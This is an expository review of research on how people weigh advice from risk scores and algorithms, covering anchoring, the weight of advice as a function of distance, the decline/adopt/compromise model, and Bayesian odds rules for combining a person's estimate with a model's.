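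The evidence against insufficient adjustment therefore comes mostly from the remaining experiment. Its 368 participants answered three general knowledge questions, such as how many members the United Nations has, after seeing a figure that the researchers presented as another participant's answer. A time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, but anchoring was about as strong with the limit as without it. Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may adjust back and forth instead of steadily away from the anchor, in which case extra time wouldn't necessarily take them further from it.

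### A dispute over what counts as anchoring bias

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about time in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They asked 47 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. For each student, participants saw facts such as absences and past failures, along with a model's prediction of "pass" or "fail".

Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people anchor less on a model's predictions when they have more time. They measured anchoring as agreement with the model. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases for which this was true, but on new cases it was right only 66.5% of the time. For the 36 test cases, they also reversed eight of its correct predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58.3%. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. They disagreed with the reversed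 predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

However, the reversed predictions were all wrong, so disagreeing with one meant giving the right answer. The rise from 48% to 67% is therefore a rise in accuracy. People might have improved in the same way without the model, just because they had time to read about the student, and this experiment had no group without the model to test that.

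A second experiment, with 479 people, did have one. It used a weaker model that was right about 60% of the time, and extra time made little difference. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, people were right 37.5% of the time with 25 seconds and 36.4% of the time with 17.5 seconds. The trend in the first experiment would have implied a difference of 7 or 8 percentage points, although the wrong predictions here were the model's own mistakes rather than reversed predictions.

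The second experiment gives much better evidence that the model influenced people. On cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence, participants who had 25 seconds and no model were right 61.8% of the time. Participants who had the same time but saw the model's prediction were right on 37.5% of the same cases. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this difference to anchoring bias.

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects that people had good reason to trust the model, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and had arranged the practice cases to confirm it. Participants would have had to ignore the model completely to avoid any loss when it was wrong, and following it helped them when it was right. Overall, the groups with the model were right between 61.0% and 61.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the group without it.

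Rastogi and colleagues' own mathematical model can make this objection precise. They describe a person's judgement as a product of odds:

final odds = (prior odds)^γ × (evidence from the student's profile)^α × (evidence from the model)^β

The prior odds are the person's odds before seeing the case, and each piece of evidence is expressed as the factor by which it should multiply those odds. An unbiased person has exponents of 1. Anchoring bias means that β, the exponent on the model's prediction, is greater than 1, so the person gives the prediction too much weight.

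Suppose a participant thinks from the profile that a student has a 20% chance of passing, or odds of 1 to 4. The model predicts a pass. If the model is 85% accurate for passes and fails alike, its prediction should multiply the odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. That raises the chance of a pass to 59%, so an unbiased participant who believes the researchers should agree with the model. If she knew its accuracy was 58.3%, she would multiply the odds by only 1.4. That would raise the chance of a pass to 26%, so she should disagree with the model.

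An observer who assumed that this participant knew the true accuracy would estimate her β at about 5, because 1.4 raised to the power of 5.2 is about 5.7. Her β is actually 1, and her only error was believing the researchers. The rate of agreement can't distinguish a person who gives the model too much weight from one whom the researchers misinformed.

Collins adds that agreement with the model can't show whether participants adjusted from its prediction either. A participant might start from the prediction and reason away from it, or might defer to the model unless something in the profile looks clearly wrong. Both processes end in the same kind of answer, a "pass" or a "fail".

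Rastogi and colleagues showed that a model's mistakes can lead people to wrong answers they would not have given alone, but not that people trusted the model more than 85% accuracy would justify. Collins's reply doesn't show that people trusted it the right amount, since they may still have given it too much weight for a model that accurate. To settle this, a study would need to collect probability estimates with and without the model and state the model's accuracy honestly.

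One result suggests that at least some of the influence was learning. Another group had the same 25 seconds for low-confidence cases, but also saw a label marking the model's confidence as low. When the model was wrong in these cases, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the group without the label. A purely mechanical pull would not have depended on what people knew about the model's confidence.

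### Stopping early when thinking is costly

Even when people adjust too little, they may have a sensible reason to stop. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) modelled estimation as a series of guesses, each of which depends on the one before. With enough steps, the starting number would no longer matter. But the guesses become reasonably accurate well before that, and a person whose time is valuable may do best to stop while the answer is still too close to the starting number. This is the resource-rational account of anchoring, in which some bias remains because removing it would take more time than the extra accuracy is worth.

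In a simplified example with invented numbers, a doctor starts from a risk score of 40% and would reach 20% if she could think without limit. Each round of thinking halves the remaining distance to 20%, but she considers the effort of a round as bad as 4 points of error. The first round takes her to 30%, removing 10 points of error, and the second takes her to 25%, removing another 5. A third would remove only 2.5 points, so she should stop at 25%.

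If she is busier and would accept 6 points of error to avoid another round, she should stop at 30%. If mistakes matter twice as much, so that she would accept only 2 points of error to avoid a round, she should continue to 22.5%.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested both predictions in two experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This held whether they produced the starting number themselves or were given it. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differed so much from the usual anchoring experiments that it is unclear whether the effect was anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment is also evidence against the account, because paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel.

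A time limit made no difference to answers about general knowledge, but those participants earned nothing for accuracy, so even the ones with unlimited time had little reason to keep adjusting. This makes the result less of a problem for the resource-rational account.

In the example, the doctor weighs her own effort against her own error. In a real clinic, she saves the time but most of the harm from a wrong estimate falls on the patient, so a stopping point that suits her may be too early for the patient.

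## Do people move further when the score is further from their own estimate?

A doctor who puts a patient's risk of bowel cancer at 20% might go up to 25% after seeing a score of 30%. If the score had been 60%, she might have gone up to 32%. She would have moved further, by 12 percentage points instead of 5, but she would have given the score less weight, because 12 points is 0.3 of the 40-point gap and 5 points is 0.5 of the 10-point gap.

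Whether she "discounts" distant scores therefore depends on whether the measure is the number of points she moves or the share of the gap she closes. The number of points determines whether her estimate reaches the level at which she would refer the patient to a specialist. The share is a better guide to how much she trusts the calculator compared with herself. Researchers have often measured only the share and drawn conclusions about both.

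### Two models of distant advice

Sherif and Hovland published social judgement theory in 1961 to explain how people change their attitudes. According to the theory, people shift toward messages that are fairly close to their own view, but when a message is far outside the range they find acceptable, they think of counterarguments or doubt whoever sent it. Applied to advice, the theory predicts that people move their estimates more as the gap between the advice and their own estimate grows, up to a point, and then move less. A doctor who estimates a 5% risk and sees a score of 90% might decide something is wrong with the calculator and stay at 5%.

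Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, compared this theory with a simpler stimulus-response model, which treats the gap as a stimulus, like the brightness of a light. In this model, a larger gap always produces a larger movement, but each extra point may add less than the one before as people become less sensitive.

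Two formulas with invented numbers show how the models differ:

social judgement: movement = 0.6 × gap − 0.01 × gap²

stimulus-response: movement = 1.6 × √gap

| Gap (points) | Social judgement: movement | Weight | Stimulus-response: movement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 5.1 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 0.40 | 7.2 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 0.30 | 8.8 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 10.1 | 0.25 |
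| 50 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 11.3 | 0.23 |

The weight falls in both models as the gap grows, and the models are hard to tell apart up to a gap of 30 points. Beyond 30 points, movement shrinks in the first model and keeps growing in the second. A falling weight is therefore not enough to show that people reject distant advice.

Schultze and his co-authors also added a threshold to each model. A doctor who estimated 20% may treat a score of 22% as agreement and keep her estimate. If people often do this, the weight they give advice should be low when the advice is very close to their own estimate, rise as the gap grows, and then fall.

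### Dates of historical events

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) provided early evidence that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. Students estimated the years of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then saw another student's estimate and answered again. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

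In one experiment with 48 students, a computer searched 120 earlier answers to each question for one that was near, moderately far or far from the participant's own. These were on average 24, 50 and 94 years away. Yaniv split the students into a more and a less knowledgeable half by the accuracy of their first answers. Multiplying the average weight students gave the other answer by its average distance shows roughly how many years they moved.

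| Students | Near advice | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable: weight | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| More knowledgeable: approximate movement | 8 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| Less knowledgeable: weight | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Less knowledgeable: approximate movement | 11 years | 27 years | 46 years |

The more knowledgeable students gave advice far from their own estimates about half the weight they gave near advice, but they still moved about twice as far toward it. Yaniv had predicted that the weight would fall with distance, based on social judgement theory and similar accounts of attitude change. The movements fit the stimulus-response model better, because they kept growing with distance, but more slowly. The less knowledgeable students showed no clear fall in weight.

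In another experiment, with 76 students, the computer made up the advice by shifting each student's own answer up or down by 15 to 75 years. This time students in both halves gave far advice less weight than near advice, with the weight falling from 0.31 to 0.23 in one half and from 0.38 to 0.30 in the other. The far advice was about four times as distant as the near advice, so students in both halves still moved roughly three times as far toward it.

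Giving less weight to more distant advice can be reasonable. In the experiment with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half were off by 35 years on average before they saw any advice, while the others were off by 64. If advice differs by 94 years from the estimate of someone who is usually off by about 35, the advice is probably further from the truth. In the experiment with made-up advice, the knowledgeable students also had some sense of which distant advice to believe, giving it a weight of 0.27 when it pointed toward the true date and 0.18 when it pointed away.

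### When the advice almost agrees

Yaniv sorted advice into three broad bands. Advice in the nearest band averaged 24 years from people's own estimates in one experiment and 15 to 20 years in the other, so he couldn't see how people respond to advice that almost matches their own answer. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt varied the gap between advice and estimate in small steps across six experiments with 344 students. The students estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of events in German history. They believed the advice came from earlier participants, but a computer had produced it by changing their own estimates, usually by 5% to 75%, and by up to 150% in later experiments.

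When the advice was closest, students in the first experiment left their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time. This share fell quickly as the distance grew and then levelled off. Combining all six experiments, the researchers fitted a curve to the weight of advice, with the distance expressed as a percentage of the initial estimate:

weight = 0.013 + 0.101 × ln(distance) − 0.0016 × distance

The article rounds the last coefficient to 0.002, but the position of the peak implies 0.0016. The curve gives a weight of about 0.17 for advice that differs by 5%, a peak of 0.33 at about 64%, and 0.28 at 150%. The rise is much more certain than the fall, because the decline was not statistically significant when Schultze and colleagues analysed only the advice beyond the peak.

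In every experiment, students moved further in absolute terms when the advice was further from their initial estimate. This increase slowed noticeably only in the largest experiment on calories, and it never reversed. On the fitted curve, a student moves by less than 1% of the initial estimate when the advice is 5% away, and by about 42% when it is 150% away. The curve had a similar shape whether the researchers described the adviser as one of the best of 100 earlier participants or as one of the worst quarter.

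Students who didn't move toward near advice may still have learned from it. They rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice, and near advice raised it most. In the first experiment, the increase disappeared once the advice was more than about 35% to 40% away from their own estimate. A doctor who says 20%, sees 21% and stays at 20% has a weight of advice of zero, but the score may have made her much surer of her answer.

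These results don't transfer directly to risk scores. A gap equal to 64% of the initial estimate is about 3 percentage points for a doctor who says 5%, and 32 for one who says 50%. Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, while distances and calories have no upper limit. In the three experiments where advice differed from the student's estimate by up to 140% or 150%, the most distant advice was always higher than the estimate, so these experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to advice far below their own estimate.

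### Family doctors and a real risk score

Pálfi and colleagues examined the same question with the QCancer risk scores. They had some reason to expect doctors to reject scores far from their own estimates. In a 2015 study by Chiang and colleagues, 15 family doctors tried the QCancer calculator in consultations with actors. The experienced doctors said they ignored it when it conflicted with their own judgement, but the study didn't measure whether they did.

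Pálfi and colleagues recruited 157 doctors with an average of about 14 years of experience. Each judged 20 patients in two sessions of ten, at least a day apart. The calculated risks ranged from 0.6% to 57%, with a median of about 4%.

Doctors' initial estimates differed from the score by an average of 16.5 percentage points in either direction. After seeing the score, doctors moved toward it by an average of 10.2 points and ended an average of 6.4 points away. Only nine of the 3,140 responses moved further from the score.

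The doctors' average weight of 0.54 is high compared with most studies of advice, and their median was 0.60. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, reports average weights of 0.32 when the researchers' description of the advice suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. The doctors may have been unusually open to calculators, because they knew the study's topic when they volunteered.

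To see how movement depended on the gap, Pálfi and colleagues fitted a curve. Without the regression's constant term, it is:

movement = 0.78 × gap − 0.002 × gap²

For a gap of 10 points, this gives 7.8 − 0.2 = 7.6 points of movement, or 0.76 of the gap. For a gap of 40 points, it gives 31.2 − 3.2 = 28 points, or 0.70 of the gap. The doctor moves nearly four times as far but closes a slightly smaller share. The curve would turn downward only at a gap of 195 points, and two percentages can't differ by more than 100. So the doctors' movement didn't follow the rise and fall that social judgement theory predicts. (People who judged strangers' ages in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also changed their probabilities more when an AI's verdict contradicted them more strongly.)

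Those shares are too high because they leave out the formula's constant term. At the average gap of 16.5 points, the formula without the constant gives about 12 points of movement, but the doctors moved only 10.2. The constant must therefore be negative, roughly −2 points judging by the published averages. Including it matters for small gaps and changes how the share depends on the gap.

| Gap | Movement without constant | Share closed | Movement with constant of −2 | Share closed |
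|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.9 | 0.77 | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| 10 points | 7.6 | 0.76 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 20 points | 14.8 | 0.74 | 12.8 | 0.64 |
| 40 points | 28.0 | 0.70 | 26.0 | 0.65 |
| 60 points | 39.6 | 0.66 | 37.6 | 0.63 |

When the formula includes the constant, the share rises until the gap is about 30 points and then hardly falls. Schultze and colleagues found a similar curve for questions about capitals and calories. Pálfi and colleagues describe the share as shrinking with distance, which is true when the formula omits the constant but probably not for the doctors' smaller gaps.

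The averages also support this, without relying on the curve. Dividing the average movement by the average gap gives 10.2 ÷ 16.5 = 0.62, which counts each response in proportion to its gap. The plain average of the weights, which counts every response equally, is lower, at 0.54, so the doctors must have tended to close a larger share of large gaps than of small ones. Doctors who went past the score can't explain the difference, because the average distance from the score fell by 10.1 points, almost the same as the average movement of 10.2 points.

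The doctors' 0.54 includes gaps of a single point, so it would probably have been higher if Pálfi and colleagues had left out small gaps, as Fogliato and colleagues did for the Pennsylvania offenders.

Schultze and colleagues assigned the students' gaps, but each doctor's gap depended on the patient and on the doctor's own estimate. Doctors with a 40-point gap might have seen a different kind of patient from those with a 5-point gap, or been less sure of their estimates. Half of the scores were also below about 4%, so large gaps for those patients occurred only when the doctor estimated a higher risk than the calculator. The doctors' curve therefore doesn't show how the same doctor would respond to a more distant score for the same patient.

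### Confidence and information about the calculator

Pálfi and colleagues also asked the doctors for the narrowest range they were almost certain contained their estimate. After the doctors saw the score, the average width of this range fell from 18.5 to 16.0 points. Doctors narrowed the range in 41% of responses, left it unchanged in 42% and widened it in 17%. The ranges narrowed most when the gap between the score and the doctor's estimate was small, as one would expect if doctors took a nearby score as confirmation. But the fitted line predicted some narrowing for any gap up to 56 points, so even a score well away from a doctor's estimate usually didn't make the doctor less certain.

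Doctors with wider initial ranges moved further, by about a third of a point for each extra point of width. Pálfi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that less confident people take more advice. Part of the relationship may be arithmetic, because a doctor who says 2% has far less room for a wide range or a large downward movement than one who says 50%. The analysis did not hold constant the gap between the score and the doctor's own estimate, so it can't separate the two explanations.

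Most of the doctors who had read about QCancer's development and accuracy said they understood and trusted this information, but reading it made almost no difference to how far they moved their estimates. Among doctors with the same gap between their own estimate and the score, those who had read the information moved 0.37 points further (95% confidence interval −1.17 to 1.90). The Bayes factor was about three to one in favour of no effect, which only just met the researchers' threshold for sufficient evidence.

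The difference was 1.42 points in a simpler analysis that ignored the gap, and the same kind of test favoured an effect by about two to one. The informed doctors seem to have started slightly further from the score, which would explain why they moved more in that comparison. Pálfi and colleagues suggest that the information had little effect because most of the doctors already thought well of cancer calculators.

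### Keep, adopt or compromise

Although the average weight was 0.54, doctors moved roughly halfway to the calculator's score, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, in only 12% of responses. They kept their initial estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the score in 27%.

Whether all doctors move partway toward a score or only some adopt it can matter to patients, even when the average estimate is the same. Suppose 100 doctors, each with a different patient, estimate the risk at 2%, see a score of 5%, and refer anyone whose risk they judge to be at least 3%. If every doctor closes 54% of the gap, they all end at about 3.6% and refer their patients. If 54 doctors adopt the score and 46 keep their own estimate, the average is still about 3.6%, but 46 patients don't get a referral.

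Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a two-stage model that separates these responses. In the first stage, a person either declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. Only people who compromise reach the second stage, in which they choose a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight is then:

average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × average weight among those who compromise

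In the doctors' study, about 44% of responses fell between the two extremes. The average weight in those responses must have been about 0.61 for the overall average to be 0.54, because 0.27 + 0.44 × 0.61 ≈ 0.54. Doctors who compromised therefore tended to end closer to the score than to their own estimate.

In the model, the gap can affect each stage separately. Suppose that when the advice is very near, 80% of people keep their estimate and the rest close half the gap, so the average weight is 0.1. If only 30% keep their estimate when the advice is further away, and the rest still close half the gap, the average weight rises to 0.35. The whole increase comes from more people changing their estimates.

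Himmelstein and Budescu found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data from Schultze and colleagues. Advice close to people's own estimates had a low weight mainly because some people declined it outright, while the general tendency to favour one's own estimate came from how far people moved when they compromised. In their reanalysis of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people were more likely to adopt a number completely when it was labelled as an algorithm's, but those who compromised did not move noticeably further toward it.

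The frequency of each response varies a great deal. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026, applied the two-stage model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Full adoption was relatively rare, so the doctors' 27% is unusual. Pálfi and colleagues note that people in earlier studies typically adopted advice less than 10% of the time. They think the doctors may have adopted it more often because it came from a calculator built on patient data rather than from another person.

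### One person at a time

Studies of machine advice have reached conflicting conclusions about the effect of distance. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, cites a laboratory experiment in which people were more likely to follow an expert AI when its recommendation was close to their own judgement. The review recommends that future studies measure distance more finely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which people gave more weight to more distant advice and another in which distance made no difference.

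Averaging across people may partly hide how individuals respond to distant scores. If half of a group adopts every score, and the other half adopts only scores within 30 points of their own estimate, the group's average weight on the score falls from 1 to 0.5 beyond 30 points, even though no individual has a weight of 0.5 at any distance.

To avoid this, Love and colleagues collected enough judgements from each of 89 people to analyse each person separately. Participants saw a display of blue and orange dots and used a slider to estimate the proportion of each colour. They then saw a recommendation, moved the slider again, and learned the true answer. Each person did this more than 80 times. In the first and last phases, the recommendations were always within 1.5 percentage points of the true proportion.

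For each person and phase, the researchers compared three models, in which movement was proportional to the gap (a constant weight), to its square root (a weight that falls with distance) or to its square (a weight that rises with distance). The constant-weight model fitted 36 people best in both the first and last phases, and 77 people in at least one of them. Four people consistently gave more weight to distant recommendations, and nobody consistently gave them less.

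This is good evidence that many people can give advice a steady weight, but accurate advice was rarely far from their own estimates, because their first answers were off by only about 3 points on average. We can't tell from this experiment how they would have responded to a 40-point gap. Participants also made the same kind of judgement repeatedly and learned the answer each time, which may have helped them settle on one strategy.

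Love and colleagues also question whether people really choose between keeping their own estimate and adopting the recommendation. Their histogram of weights had peaks at 0 and 1, but these disappeared when they stopped clipping the weights. About 26% of the weights were below 0 or above 1, and clipping had moved them to exactly 0 or 1. These weights often occurred because the recommendation was very close to the person's own estimate, so a slight slip of the mouse moved the slider past it or the wrong way.

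The same objection doesn't apply to the doctors, who typed whole numbers. Pálfi and colleagues clipped fewer than 4% of the weights they could calculate, while 56% were at 0 or 1. In most cases the doctors either kept their own estimate or adopted the calculator's, although they couldn't compromise on a one-point gap using whole numbers.

People in the dots experiment reacted much more to finding out that the recommendations were wrong than to seeing them differ from their own estimates. In the middle phase, the recommendations suddenly became less reliable and could be up to 10 points from the truth. On the first of these trials, before any feedback could reveal the change, people gave the recommendation an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before. The statistical evidence for this small drop was weak. Over the whole phase, in which feedback showed them how wrong the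 recommendations were, the average weight was 0.32.

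## Which way should an estimate move after seeing the score?

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and then sees a model's score of 70%. Even if she and the model are both perfectly calibrated, the right final estimate could be 90% or 51%, depending on how common the disease is. Lowering her estimate a little, perhaps to 75%, seems natural, but she can't tell from the 10-percentage-point gap alone whether to move up or down.

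### A rule for independent evidence

Suppose that half of the patients at her clinic have the disease. She would have said 50% before examining this patient, so her examination must have given her evidence of the disease. The model also starts from 50%, and a blood test that she hasn't seen raises its estimate to 70%. The blood test is weaker evidence than her examination, but it also suggests disease, so the score should make her more confident that the patient has it.

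Now suppose that 90% of the clinic's patients have the disease. Her 80% means she found something reassuring, and the model's 70% means the blood test was reassuring too. A doctor who knew both results should estimate a probability below 70%.

Odds give the exact answers, because new evidence multiplies them. With a base rate of 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1. Her 80% equals odds of 4 to 1, so the examination multiplied the odds by 4. The model's 70% equals odds of 7 to 3, so the blood test multiplied them by 2.33. Together they give odds of 1 × 4 × 2.33 = 9.33 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

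With a base rate of 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1. The examination multiplied them by 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 and the blood test by 2.33 ÷ 9 = 0.26. Together they give odds of about 1.04, or 51%. In general:

combined odds = person's odds × model's odds ÷ base-rate odds

A person should raise her estimate whenever the score is above the base rate and lower it whenever the score is below. Her initial estimate affects her final estimate, but not the direction of the change.

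| Base rate | Right final estimate | Weight of advice | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% | −1.88 | 0 |
| 50% | 90.3% | −1.03 | 0 |
| 70% | 80.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 75.7% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 70.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 50.9% | 2.91 | 1 |

If a doctor estimates 80% and then sees a score of 70%, she should settle on a number between the two only if the base rate is between 70% and 80%. The table shows that at a base rate of 50%, the ideal doctor moves away from the score, which gives her a weight of advice of about −1. Researchers who clip negative weights to zero would record her as having ignored the score.

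A score can justify a large change in a person's estimate even when the two are equal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. A doctor who has flagged a patient and estimates 6.5% should therefore go up by more than 76 points on seeing that the AI's score is also 6.5%.

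The rule requires both sources to be calibrated. If only 70% of the patients the doctor rates at 80% have the disease, the rule should use 70% in place of her 80%. The two pieces of evidence must also be independent given the outcome. Among patients who have the disease, a worrying examination must not make a worrying blood test any more likely, and the same must hold among patients who don't have it. Across all patients, the two results will still tend to agree because both depend on whether the patient has the disease.

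### Calibration is not enough

Without independence, two calibrated estimates barely narrow down what the combined estimate should be. Suppose the doctor estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, 80 of whom have it, and the model gives 20 of those 100 a 70% chance. The doctor is calibrated across the 100 patients whether all 20 have the disease or none of them do and the other 80 all have it. The model could also be calibrated in either case, if it has given 70% to many patients outside this group.

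Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. It covers every fixed rule that converts two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no prediction, such as averaging them or following the most confident source. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same source, it does worse than the least accurate source in some situations. The one exception is that a calibrated source is safe to follow when it gives 0% or 100%, whatever the other source's figure. A source that gives 95% is not safe to follow, because that figure may no longer hold among the cases where the other source disagrees.

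This worst-case result shows that a person needs to know something beyond the two numbers, though it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. According to Peng and colleagues, methods that combine predictions successfully rely on either independence or data about how the sources' predictions and the outcomes occur together. A doctor who sees a score on a screen usually has neither.

### What score should the person expect?

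The weight of advice treats a person's own estimate as the dividing line, so that a higher score should pull the estimate up and a lower one should pull it down. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, worked out when a weighted average of this kind follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. They considered a decision-maker who has specified only what she expects the experts' opinions to be on average, and they required her formula to meet a consistency condition. For one person and one score, the result is:

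final estimate = initial estimate + w × (score − expected score)

Here w is a weight, and the expected score is the average score she would predict before seeing it. Romeijn (2020) explains in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* that the formula becomes an ordinary weighted average of her estimate and the score when the expected score equals her estimate.

The doctor who puts the chance of disease at 80% should expect a lower score from the model, on average, if the base rate is 50% and the model has separate evidence. Suppose the model gives only two scores, 70% and 30%. Patients with the disease get the higher score 70% of the time, and patients without it get the higher score 30% of the time. The doctor should then expect the higher score with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Her expected score is therefore 0.62 × 70% + 0.38 × 30%, or about 55%.

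Her own estimate was 80%, and she should have expected a score of 55%. A score of 70% should therefore move her up to 90%, even though it is below her own estimate, and a score of 30% should move her down to 63%. The odds rule gives the same two answers. Genest and Schervish also derived a product formula of that kind for experts whose opinions are independent both given that the event happens and given that it doesn't.

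### Agreement as evidence

Philosophers discuss a version of this question under the name of peer disagreement, which concerns how to respond to someone whose judgement one respects. A popular answer is to split the difference. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that people should multiply their odds instead:

new odds = one's own odds × the other person's odds

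This is the odds rule with a base rate of 50%. Easwaran and colleagues trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole. The formula gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem if, for example, one thinks the other person's chance of reporting a given probability is proportional to that probability when the claim is true, and to 1 minus that probability when the claim is false.

Easwaran and colleagues argue for multiplying the odds mainly with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident that a certain dose is right for a patient. She asks an equally qualified colleague, who has worked out the dose independently and is 96% confident in the same answer. Splitting the difference would lower her confidence to 96.5%, although her colleague has just confirmed her conclusion. Multiplying the odds raises it to just under 99.9%. Easwaran and colleagues call it "synergy"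 when the right estimate lies outside the range of the two opinions.

The result of averaging also depends on the order in which people meet. Someone at 30% who averages first with a person at 50% and then with a person at 80% ends at 60%, but she ends at 52.5% if she meets them in the opposite order. Multiplying the odds gives about 63% in either order.

The plain rule has a weakness, because it treats 50% as no information. Suppose you don't know Bob's birthday, so you give each day a chance of about 1 in 365. Alice tells you it is either 8 April or 9 April, with a 50% chance of each. If you apply the plain rule to the claim that his birthday is 8 April, you stay at 1 in 365. Easwaran and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to all the days at once, which gives 50%. Dividing by the base-rate odds, as in the doctor's case, also gives 50%.

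When people share background knowledge, another person's estimate should move them only if it differs from what that knowledge already implies. If friends in Southern California all know that it is sunny 80% of the time, a friend who gives Saturday an 80% chance of sun has added no information, and only a figure above or below 80% should change anyone's estimate. Dietrich argues that, for groups in general, combining people's private information efficiently requires knowing their initial opinions as well as their final ones.

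A more serious objection is that some events stay uncertain no matter how much anyone knows. In another of their examples, two people draw a coin from an urn in which every coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three. Each has separate evidence about which kind it is, and each puts the chance of heads at 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, but both know the chance can't be above 67%.

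Easwaran and colleagues reply that one should apply the rule to the kind of coin. Each person's 60% for heads implies a 60% chance that the coin is biased. Multiplying those odds raises the chance that it is biased to 69%, which makes the chance of heads about 62%. (The article gives 63%, but its formula gives 61.5%.)

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example of the same problem. A coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, both flips land heads, and each expert now gives the next flip a 67% chance of heads. Multiplying the odds gives 80%, but someone who saw both flips should say 75%. Multiplying gives the wrong answer because the two flips are not independent given the result of the next flip, since all three depend on the coin's unknown bias.

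According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), multiplying opinions about such underlying chances does effectively add another person's evidence to one's own. If the two experts said how likely they thought each possible bias was, multiplying those opinions would give the correct 75%. A risk score is a single number, so a person who sees it can't combine it with their own opinion in this way.

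How much this matters probably depends on what the score predicts. A patient either has bowel cancer or doesn't when the doctor sees them, and the disease causes some of the evidence. Whether a defendant reoffends within two years depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Two sources that both give evidence about the defendant's general tendency to reoffend are more like the experts watching the coin, so the odds rule would overstate how far one source should move the other's estimate.

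### When the person and the model share evidence

If the two experts had instead watched the same flip, each would still give heads a 67% chance, but 67% would also be the right combined answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this contrast to explain that some kind of average is sensible when the experts' evidence is identical or overlaps heavily. When experts have separate evidence, their average is too close to the base rate. A common correction, which forecasters call extremizing, is to move the average further from the base rate.

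In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) explain that each forecast already includes the base rate, so an average of two forecasts counts it twice. Making the average more extreme should therefore mean moving it away from the base rate, not away from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one because it is further from 10%.

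They also show that shared evidence can reverse the correction. In a case based on one of their examples, two analysts start by giving a future borrower a 50% chance of defaulting, and each then looks at two past borrowers. One sees two defaults and says 75%, while the other sees one default and says 50%. The average is 62.5%. If the analysts saw four different borrowers between them, the right combined estimate is 67%, which is further from the 50% base rate than the average is. If one defaulting borrower was seen by both, the right estimate is 60%, which is closer to the base rate.

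The odds rule can allow for overlap if one knows what the shared evidence implies. The person and the model then both start from the probability that this evidence supports, so it takes the place of the base rate:

combined odds = person's odds × model's odds ÷ odds given the shared evidence

This makes a large difference for the doctor who estimates a 20% risk of bowel cancer and sees a score of 40%. Suppose that 1% of the patients in her practice have the disease. If she used that as the base rate and treated the score as independent of her own evidence, she would put the patient's risk at 94%. That calculation counts both figures as strong evidence because they are far above 1%, but they are high largely because she and the calculator considered the same symptoms. If those symptoms alone support a risk of 30%, using 30% in the formula instead of 1% gives 28%. Her estimate should still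 rise, because 40% is above 30%, but by 8 points rather than 74.

At one extreme of the same formula, the calculator has used everything the doctor knows and more. The shared evidence is then all of her evidence, and it supports her own 20%. Her odds cancel out, leaving the model's, so she should adopt the 40%. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who pool what they know, after which only one collects more evidence. The other should then adopt that person's new opinion. The doctor should treat a risk score this way only if the model has made full use of what she knows, which calibration alone does not guarantee.

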